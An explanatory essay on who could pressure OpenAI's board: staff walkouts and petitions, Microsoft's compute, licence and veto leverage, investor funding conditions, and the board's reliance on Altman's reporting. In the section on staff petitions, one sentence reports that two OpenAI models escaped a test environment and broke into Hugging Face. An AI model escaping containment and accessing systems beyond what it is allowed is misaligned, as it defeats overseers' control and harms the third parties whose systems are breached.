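The letter did not firmly commit its signatories to resign. They wrote that they "may" resign and join Microsoft, according to Neowin, although they also threatened to leave "imminently" if the board refused their demands. Signing was much less risky than resigning. Employees with a financial motive would even be expected to sign and then stay, since leaving would have cost them the equity they were trying to protect. Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover lost equity.

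But the staff had more than one place to go. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees on US visas. For visa holders, this reduced one of the largest risks of quitting. An investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

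According to the same report, the directors were at first prepared to test the threat. They gave way the next day, so nobody knows how many people would have left, but the earlier condition for a worthwhile dismissal can be used to estimate roughly how many departures would have been too many. In the first example, where money and compute were likely to continue, dismissal is worthwhile only if more than two thirds of the lab's capability stays. If capability were spread evenly over 770 people, about 257 departures, or 34 percent of those who signed, would be enough to make dismissal not worthwhile.

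The directors could therefore have had good reason to give way even if they believed that nearly two thirds of the signatories were bluffing. The first departures would also have reduced the value of the other signatories' equity, which might have persuaded those who were bluffing to leave too.

### Staff who want caution

Employees can also press a lab to be more careful. In February 2026 more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on using AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) suggested that the letter could push the signers' employers towards the same limits.

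A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition published on 28 July 2026. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow development deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. The petition followed OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

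On the first day, 330 of the 1,134 signatories were from OpenAI, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* reports that the number from OpenAI later reached 394. That was a small part of the company, which had grown a lot since 2023. A tally in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used LinkedIn to estimate OpenAI's staff at 10,473, of which 394 would be just under 4 percent. But the OpenAI signatories included the chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Pachocki, who had quit in protest at Altman's dismissal and was now chief scientist.

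Unlike the 2023 letter, the petition contained no threat to resign, and the signatories were not defying their managers. In June, Altman and Pachocki had themselves called for an international body that could help slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. OpenAI endorsed the petition, and although Altman did not sign it, he argued that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. The petition is therefore good evidence that some staff want the option of a slowdown, but it does little to show that they could force one on an unwilling chief executive.

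They also disagreed about how far to go. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that survival required companies to coordinate a slowdown, while another OpenAI signatory was "not in favor of stopping". On the first day, 267 signatories across all companies withheld their names.

Researchers who walk out of a lab because it is moving too fast can weaken that lab, but if they join a competitor, they may speed it up. The 2023 walkout did not face this difficulty, because the staff wanted one decision from one board. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view in the industry that no lab could risk slowing down alone. This helps explain why the signatories appealed to a government.

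On 4 August the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the petition and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Inside OpenAI, the position of staff who wanted caution became less secure. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing". The three wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

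A board that wanted to delay a model might still find more allies among senior staff than the directors had in 2023. But the staff who signed the petition supported slowing all the leading labs together, and a board can slow only its own lab, so the petition gives little assurance that they would stay if it did.

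## Microsoft's hold over OpenAI: computing, licences and job offers

Microsoft had offered jobs to the employees who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023. It also ran the data centres that OpenAI used, had a licence to OpenAI's models and could veto changes to OpenAI's structure. The charity's directors might have coped with any one of these sources of leverage, but together they meant that Microsoft could continue much of OpenAI's work without the charity.

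### Computing from a single supplier

OpenAI had not always depended on Microsoft. In its early years it moved between cloud providers, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. It used Amazon's cloud until 2016, when Microsoft won its business by donating $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 Microsoft balked at the cost of a project to train AI to play the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI took the project to Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained in 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning chips no different from anyone else's.

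OpenAI gave up its freedom to choose cloud providers in the first of three deals with Microsoft. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, with an option to invest a second billion, and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In March 2021 it agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, which became public only in January 2023, when Microsoft announced a further $10 billion. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later examined the contracts, and its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

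Much of Microsoft's investment came as credits for Azure, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025), though the exact share does not appear to be public. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, calls this "circular spending", because the investor's money returns to it as cloud revenue. Investing through credits also limits what the investor can lose. One cloud company, which the report does not name, reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its AI partner ran out of money.

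A supplier can slow this kind of funding more easily than it can take back cash. In November 2023, Microsoft had yet to provide much of the $13 billion. Kahn's *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (2023) pointed out that Nadella could threaten to suspend the next instalment, or cut off computing, unless Altman returned. OpenAI might have been able to sue, but Microsoft could have done serious damage before the case reached court. OpenAI had lost $540 million in 2022 and probably could not have gone without the money for long.

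OpenAI could not have moved to another cloud quickly either. In late 2023, AI developers were waiting months to rent suitable chips from the major providers, according to FTC staff. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that its original move to Azure was still unfinished after 17 months.

Kahn was describing what Microsoft could do, and the published evidence does not show that Nadella made either threat. Shutting OpenAI down would have hurt Microsoft's customers, whom Nadella was trying to reassure that weekend. Delaying an instalment was a more believable threat, and the directors could see that risk without anyone mentioning it.

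The CMA found that Microsoft's control of computing meant it could put significant pressure on OpenAI in ordinary times too. That control had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds, although the CMA redacted the details.

### What Microsoft could do if OpenAI collapsed

Microsoft's licence was exclusive, except that OpenAI kept the same rights to its own technology. During the crisis, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work itself. He also said Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them".

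In 2026, Musk's lawyer presented that second remark as a sign of control. Nadella replied that he was talking about the technology, and about confidence in it while OpenAI was in turmoil, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. That is plausible, since customers needed reassurance that their services would continue. But the same reassurance showed OpenAI's directors that Microsoft could manage without them.

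A licence to code and model weights is more useful to people who know how the models were made. Microsoft had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft is entitled in future to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. The FTC staff quote an unnamed company that called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Nadella's claim that Microsoft could carry on alone therefore had some basis, but how hard he tried to keep OpenAI's researchers suggests he did not think Microsoft could easily do without them.

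The charity's one contractual weapon was the declaration clause, under which its board could declare AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models.

The clause was of little use to OpenAI's board in November 2023. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as AI that could do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as a human. The directors could not credibly have claimed that any of OpenAI's systems met that definition. But the clause became more threatening to Microsoft as the models improved, so Microsoft had a good reason to bargain it away before the board could use it.

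### How 85 percent became a veto

Microsoft's investment also gave it a *major decisions right*, which allowed it to block certain changes at OpenAI. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 lists mergers, dissolution, payments to partners and changes to the company's structure among these decisions. These decisions needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, the investors who did not run the partnership, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed.

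Microsoft contributed $1 billion, which was 85 percent of the limited partners' total. The other limited partners together contributed about $176 million and could not approve anything that Microsoft opposed. Microsoft's approval alone was enough to make up the required majority, but Microsoft could not start a restructuring because the charity's subsidiary managed the business.

The choice of chief executive is not among the decisions GeekWire lists, and Microsoft does not seem to have had any contractual right to block Altman's dismissal. According to the CMA, the 2019 and 2021 agreements entitled Microsoft to appoint a director to the charity's board, but it never did so, and the 2023 agreements omitted that right. One director could not have outvoted the others, but might have warned them how Microsoft and OpenAI's staff would react.

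### Revenue and the next investment

OpenAI also had to consider money that Microsoft had not yet promised. In 2022 Murati, then OpenAI's vice president of applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, according to GeekWire's account of her deposition. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to hit this target to justify Microsoft's next investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort and its business for corporate customers.

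Murati wrote the notes at the time, so they are good evidence of what Altman told the staff. They are weaker evidence of what Microsoft had demanded, because Altman was relaying the message and may have found it useful for motivating people. He was keen to please Microsoft. During negotiations in February 2021, he wrote to its executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

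It is also unclear how strict the condition was. Kahn reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was less than $30 million. If the target was for that year, OpenAI missed it badly and Microsoft invested anyway. The target may instead have been for 2023, since Kahn's figures imply that, when it signed the deal, OpenAI expected about $100 million in revenue that year. By then ChatGPT had become a huge success, which probably mattered more to Microsoft than the old target.

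Even a loose condition on funding can change what a lab does. Microsoft led OpenAI to hire salespeople and develop products to win the next investment, without needing a vote on the charity's board.

### Microsoft RAI Inc.

On the morning after Altman's dismissal, Nadella texted him, "I have one idea." By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named after "responsible artificial intelligence", and planned to file them when the Washington state office opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk" when Nadella forwarded him the message.

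Nadella's announcement about Altman and Brockman followed on Sunday. On Tuesday morning, Scott publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

Microsoft estimated that hiring the team would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. Nadella confirmed the figure in his deposition. It comes to about $32 million each for 770 people, and was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

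Such a high price gave Microsoft a strong reason to hope that nobody would accept. Nadella testified that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that he thought losing them to competitors would be worse. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said at the trial. It is hard to know whether Microsoft would have paid the full $25 billion, but the offer strengthened employees' threat to leave as long as they found it believable.

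Microsoft's job offer was also more dangerous to the charity than Salesforce's, because Microsoft, unlike Salesforce, had a licence to GPT-4 and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models.

### The veto in use

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive responsible for corporate deals, testified that Microsoft's right over major decisions covered this recapitalisation. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent, and it had little time, because a large SoftBank-led investment depended on completing the change by the end of 2025.

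Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated that OpenAI was worth $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion.

Microsoft's bank probably gave the lower figures because Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares, and a claim of a given size is a larger fraction of a less valuable company. For example, a claim worth $50 billion would be 14 percent of a company worth $353 billion, but 28 percent of one worth $177 billion.

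A preliminary agreement in September 2025 gave Microsoft a 32.5 percent stake. New investment reduced this to about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion, by the time the deal closed on 28 October. The deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. In January 2023, Smith had told Microsoft's board to expect a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, according to GeekWire's report of the trial.

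Microsoft also secured changes to the declaration clause. Under the terms published by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032 and includes models developed after AGI. A declaration could still end Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, but the charity's board can no longer use one to cut Microsoft off from new models.

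OpenAI also gained the freedom to develop some products with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing, although OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

It is unclear how much of this Microsoft owed to its veto, because OpenAI would have had to offer it something anyway for its existing licence and claim on future profits. But OpenAI had complained to the CMA in 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to gain more influence. The CMA redacted the name of the right involved, but considered the way Microsoft may have used it consistent with "a high degree of influence".

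### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft argues that none of this amounted to control. Wetter testified that it had "zero voting rights" on the restructuring. In 2023 the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. It then had very little direct contact with the directors, according to the CMA, and the published messages do not show it demanding that they reinstate him. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views on possible new directors, and that the board could have ignored his views.

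Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella told the court that investing had been a "one-way door", because Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, and that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In a 2022 email he worried that Microsoft would become like IBM, which had relied on Microsoft for the software in its personal computers and then lost ground to it.

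This dependence has since become easier to measure. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. An analysis covered in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue much higher.

Microsoft is right that it had no power to give the directors orders. The argument about dependence is weaker, at least for 2023. Microsoft depended on OpenAI's technology and researchers, but it already had a licence to the technology and was offering to hire the researchers, so it had little need of the charity. The main thing the directors could offer Microsoft was to take Altman back, and they did, which spared it a $25 billion bill.

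### What the regulators decided

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. *Material influence* is the ability to affect a company's policy significantly, *de facto control* is the ability to determine that policy in practice, and a *controlling interest* is legal control. The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control through its part in Altman's return.

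In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a "high level" of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. Microsoft admitted to having had material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage.

The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events of November 2023. The directors had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, and OpenAI's staff and executives had organised the letter. But the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

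The CMA ruled only on the partnership "in its current form", and gave particular weight to recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft's computing. It did not decide how much control Microsoft had during the five days of the crisis. The decision came only one day after the inquiry formally opened, and some critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote growth had played a part, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The long investigation beforehand makes the one-day gap less suspicious.

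In a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, FTC staff warned that spending commitments, exclusivity and technical barriers could make it hard for AI developers to change suppliers. The staff did not classify Microsoft's control over OpenAI.

Both regulators were concerned with competition, and neither asked whether a charity could still carry out its mission. A supplier can help defeat a company's board in a single dispute even if it falls well short of controlling the company's commercial policy, and Microsoft's material influence was enough to do so in November 2023.

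### More suppliers, larger bills

In April 2026 the companies loosened their ties again. The table compares the main terms, including those announced by Microsoft (2026).

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Azure only | Other clouds allowed, but Azure only for access to models through OpenAI's programming interface | Any cloud, with new products normally on Azure first |
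| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive apart from OpenAI's own rights; excludes AGI | Exclusive until AGI; covers models through 2032 | Non-exclusive; covers models through 2032 |
| Revenue sharing | Both companies pay | Continues until a panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, through 2030 and up to a cap |

The October 2025 deal took away the board's power to cut off Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI. Since April 2026, a declaration would not stop OpenAI's payments to Microsoft either. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). GeekWire cites a report that these payments are capped at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion of revenue.

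OpenAI now buys computing from many companies. Six days after the recapitalisation, it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote that moving away from a single provider made the company more resilient.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, with deals that may turn out smaller counted at their maximum value. Oracle accounts for about $300 billion of this and Microsoft for most of another $300 billion, including the $250 billion Azure commitment. Together, the two companies hold at least three quarters of the total.

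Having more suppliers makes OpenAI safer only if it can operate without one of them. Suppose it has three, and each has a 90 percent chance of continuing to supply it after the board dismisses the chief executive. If OpenAI needs any two of them, its chance of staying in operation is about 97 percent. If it needs all three, the chance falls to 73 percent, below the 90 percent it would have with a single supplier. These figures hold only if the suppliers decide independently, but the same bad news could easily worry them all.

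OpenAI could probably replace a small supplier, but replacing Oracle or Microsoft would be much harder, especially if chips were scarce. Still, no single company now supplies all of OpenAI's computing, so its board is less exposed to a threat from one supplier than it was in 2023.

OpenAI's signed spending contracts are worth about 36 times its 2025 revenue of just over $20 billion, though they run for years and its revenue is growing fast. According to AIStockWire, whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of them does not appear in the public documents. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI already owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June 2026.

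Large debts to suppliers give them a reason to keep OpenAI in business, because they would lose a great deal if it failed. For the same reason, they would probably resist a board that wanted to delay a profitable model. OpenAI would still have to pay for much of the computing during the delay, with less revenue.

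## Investors who have no vote

Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through computing, licences and job offers as well as money. Venture capital firms could use only money, and by November 2023 they had already invested most of what they had committed.

### What investors agreed to

Venture firms usually get board seats or votes in the companies they back, but those that backed OpenAI got neither. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, they accepted capped returns and control by the charity's board, despite a warning to see their money as something like a donation.

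The caps limited investors less than they might seem to. In a July 2019 email to Nadella that GeekWire reviewed, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning that the maximum payout exceeded the value of most listed companies. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

A cap on returns changes how investors behave only if they expect to reach it. Someone who put $10 million into the first round, which capped returns at 100 times the investment, could collect $1 billion before the charity received any of the excess. Until then, this investor would want much the same from OpenAI as an investor with no cap, including fast growth and a chief executive who could deliver it.

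Most of the venture firms came in later, buying their stakes through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023 that valued OpenAI at $29 billion (Mathews, 2023, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*). That money went to the people selling their shares, so these firms had no further payments to withhold from OpenAI when its board dismissed Altman seven months later.

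### What they did in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had no vote, but they could still complain. On Saturday, the day after Sam Altman's dismissal, Fortune (2023) described a "pressure campaign from angry OpenAI investors". By Sunday, the campaign looked as if it might also change the board, according to *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* (Mollman, 2023).

That night, Nadella announced that Altman would join Microsoft, which made things worse for Khosla Ventures, Thrive Capital, Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital and other investors. They had bought a share of OpenAI's future profits, which might never come if the staff moved to Microsoft. If Altman had started his own company instead, the same firms could have funded it and perhaps recovered some of their losses. That gave him another possible alternative to OpenAI, but it would have been slower than joining Microsoft because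 a new company would have needed its own chips and models.

On Monday some of the firms were exploring a lawsuit against the directors. Mathews' sources did not make clear what it would allege. In *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*, Tong, Hu and Godoy quoted two law professors who saw problems with the idea. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said that nobody was exactly "in the seat of an injured investor", since a charity controlled the company. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska thought the investors would have a "weak case", because the law gives directors wide latitude over business decisions, even those that turn out badly. He added that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might further shield the charity's directors.

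A threat to sue can work even if the suit would fail, because directors have to spend time and money defending themselves. The firms also had a reason to tell reporters about a lawsuit whether or not they meant to file one. But by the end of Monday, neither the firms nor the staff had persuaded the remaining directors to resign, The Irish Times reported. Myers thought the employees had more leverage than the venture firms. The investors' most useful money that week was probably the money they had yet to pay for employees' shares in the next tender offer, because it gave the staff a reason to want Altman back.

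Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine wrote that OpenAI's investors had no governance rights. "But they have the money," he added (quoted in Aspan, 2023, *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*). Money gives investors leverage mainly before they hand it over, and OpenAI was going to need much more.

### Funding with a deadline

OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. That October it raised $6.6 billion from Thrive, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, at a valuation of $157 billion. At the 2024 rate of loss, the money would last about 16 months.

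Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors in the round could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not completed its move to a for-profit structure within two years. Accounts of the penalty differ. The Peak, a business newsletter, cited a New York Times report that the investment would turn into debt. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that only some investors could renegotiate or withdraw. Under any of these terms, OpenAI could have faced demands for repayment in October 2026, when it would probably have spent the money.

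OpenAI in turn asked the investors not to fund rival start-ups. This is Emerson's tactic of closing off the other side's alternatives. If investors complied, a dismissed chief executive would also find it harder to raise money for a competitor.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, set a larger and more precise condition the following spring. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes an agreement of 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, including $10 billion that SoftBank planned to pass on to co-investors. The deal valued OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. The first $10 billion was due in April. The second payment, in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", and only $10 billion if it had not. OpenAI had until the end of 2025 to complete the recapitalization, or until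 early 2026 in certain circumstances.

SoftBank was asking OpenAI to replace its waterfall, the system of capped claims that set the order in which it paid out profits. SoftBank's investment would then convert into shares in a new company.

### What refusal would have cost

The recapitalisation needed the consent of both Microsoft and the charity's directors, whose duty was to the mission. The funding deals left the directors free to refuse, but refusal would have cost OpenAI $20 billion of SoftBank's money, and up to $6.6 billion more if every investor from 2024 had demanded repayment. Together, these sums exceed OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

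The total of $26.6 billion overstates the loss, because OpenAI would also have issued fewer shares, and other investors might have provided some of the missing money. SoftBank's co-investors put in $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned. But they were buying into the new structure, and money was probably harder to raise on the old terms. If OpenAI had replaced half of SoftBank's $20 billion, it would still have been $10 billion short in the year it promised Microsoft $250 billion for computing.

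The directors also had to consider what the charity would give up by agreeing. Under the old terms, it was entitled to all profits above the caps. In October 2025, it received about 26 percent of the new company's shares instead. Suppose the caps had allowed everyone else to collect $500 billion in total. That figure is invented because OpenAI has not published the details. The table leaves out the charity's small stake under the old terms and any later sales of new shares.

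| Total OpenAI eventually pays out | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |

The charity gained from the exchange if the directors expected OpenAI to be moderately successful, but it was giving up a great deal if they believed AGI would be as valuable as OpenAI had long suggested. The charity also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would bring it to about $5 trillion, and the warrant would add nothing even in the last row. The warrant could make up some of the difference if OpenAI did far better than that, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers.

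The deals also made it harder for a director to object. After OpenAI signed them, any director who wanted to keep the caps would have had to explain how the company could manage without the $20 billion.

### Did investors dictate the result?

In December 2024, between the two deals, OpenAI proposed that the new company would control the business while the charity ran projects in areas such as health care, education and science. On 5 May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, its board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control instead. OpenAI might well have kept to its earlier plan if investors had been dictating the outcome.

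The announcement also made clear that the profit caps would be removed, according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan. The group objected at the time that the revised plan did not make the mission the first duty of the new company's directors.

The May plan was compatible with SoftBank's terms, because SoftBank's published condition was about how OpenAI divided its profits and did not mention who controlled the company. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, making the financial change SoftBank had asked for while the charity kept its right to appoint the directors. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) reports that SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which took its stake to about 11 percent.

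The October 2024 condition is harder to interpret. Press accounts describe a change to a for-profit structure without saying whether a charity could still control it. If the investors had expected the charity to lose control, they still had good reason to accept less than that, because by October 2025 OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled and anyone who took their money back would have given up a large profit.

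SoftBank's threat had weakened for the same reason. At the October valuation of $500 billion, $20 billion of shares bought at the price agreed in March would have been worth more than $30 billion. SoftBank would have given up that gain by withholding the money, so it might have agreed to extend the deadline. But the directors could not count on this, because the October valuation probably assumed that the recapitalisation would go ahead.

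The restructuring was also probably not the investors' idea. According to CSET, OpenAI told them in 2024 that it planned to become a more traditional for-profit company. Executives who want a change can use a funding condition to press a hesitant board, and the published terms do not show whether OpenAI's executives resisted the deadlines or welcomed them. It is therefore too strong to say that investors dictated the restructuring. The funding conditions made keeping the caps very expensive but did not settle whether the charity would keep control.

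### Pressure from a public listing

Investors have since offered money on easier terms. SoftBank had less to ask for once the caps on investors' returns were gone. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion at a $730 billion valuation, subject only to customary closing conditions, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

The stock market could be the next source of pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had not decided when to list, and said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In July it added the chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY to its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

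In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, saying that it would be a bad time to go public "given everything happening with safety" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had given a different reason for delay, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In November, OpenAI raised $11 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). This supports Altman's claim that OpenAI does not urgently need to list, though its investors, who have put in more than $180 billion, will presumably want to sell some of their shares eventually.

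Public shareholders would have little formal control. The charity holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), any sale of the company also needs the charity's approval. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the charity could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board. Because a bidder would need the charity's consent, public shareholders could not force OpenAI to abandon its mission through the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales describe.

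According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders could remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the charity could not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carried one vote and the charity voted its 26 percent against a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares would have to support it. If the charity had sold its shares, two thirds of the shares would be enough. In either case, the charity would choose the replacements.

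Bracy's coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose such risks in full before it goes public. Disclosure would make it harder for shareholders to claim later that OpenAI had misled them. It might not make them more willing to accept the decisions of the charity's board, since the investors who campaigned for Altman's return in 2023 had also agreed to let the board decide.

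Shareholders who disliked a decision could also sell. If the charity halted a model and the share price fell by 10 percent, OpenAI would lose $125 billion of its $1.25 trillion value on paper. The charity would bear about $32 billion of that loss if it still held 26 percent. Raising new money would become more expensive, and employees paid in shares would see their losses immediately. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but employees can consider their own when deciding whether to stay.

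## The board's dependence on the chief executive

Altman dealt constantly with OpenAI's staff, Microsoft and the investors, but the outside directors rarely did. The directors relied on him to tell them what the company was doing, keep the support of its partners and senior staff, and raise the money it needed, and they took on all three jobs when they dismissed him.

### What Altman told the directors

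OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling Toner or McCauley, who found out from screenshots on Twitter. According to GeekWire, McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a "major release" could happen without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she gave much the same account in a podcast interview well before the trial. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, also testified that the board had objected. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She had a reason to help Musk's case, but her account agrees with the others on this point.

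Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" built on existing technology, and that the board had been talking for months about a chat product. He acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. Both sides may be right, since directors can know that a company is planning a product without knowing when it will come out. Altman may not have expected it to reach 100 million users within two months. But his reply shows that he decided which releases were important enough to mention. Brockman and Sutskever, who also sat on the board, could presumably have told the outside directors, but apparently neither did.

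The disputes over safety reviews are more serious because they concern things Altman said. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that this safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, also describes a test that Microsoft ran in India without the safety board's approval. McCauley heard about the test from an employee, although Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors.

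According to Murati, Altman told her in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the safety board. Asked under oath whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). It is less clear whether the model did skip the review. Sutskever, who gave the directors a written account of the episode, later admitted that he did not know.

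The directors also discovered that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had $175 million to invest in other companies. He testified that he had owned it only temporarily. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he was the one senior executive without OpenAI equity, and giving the fund to anyone else would have caused tax problems. He said he never received any money from it. His reasons for owning the fund do not explain why the directors had to find out about it for themselves. OpenAI's rules limited how many directors could have a financial stake and when they could vote, and the board could apply those rules only if it knew what its members owned.

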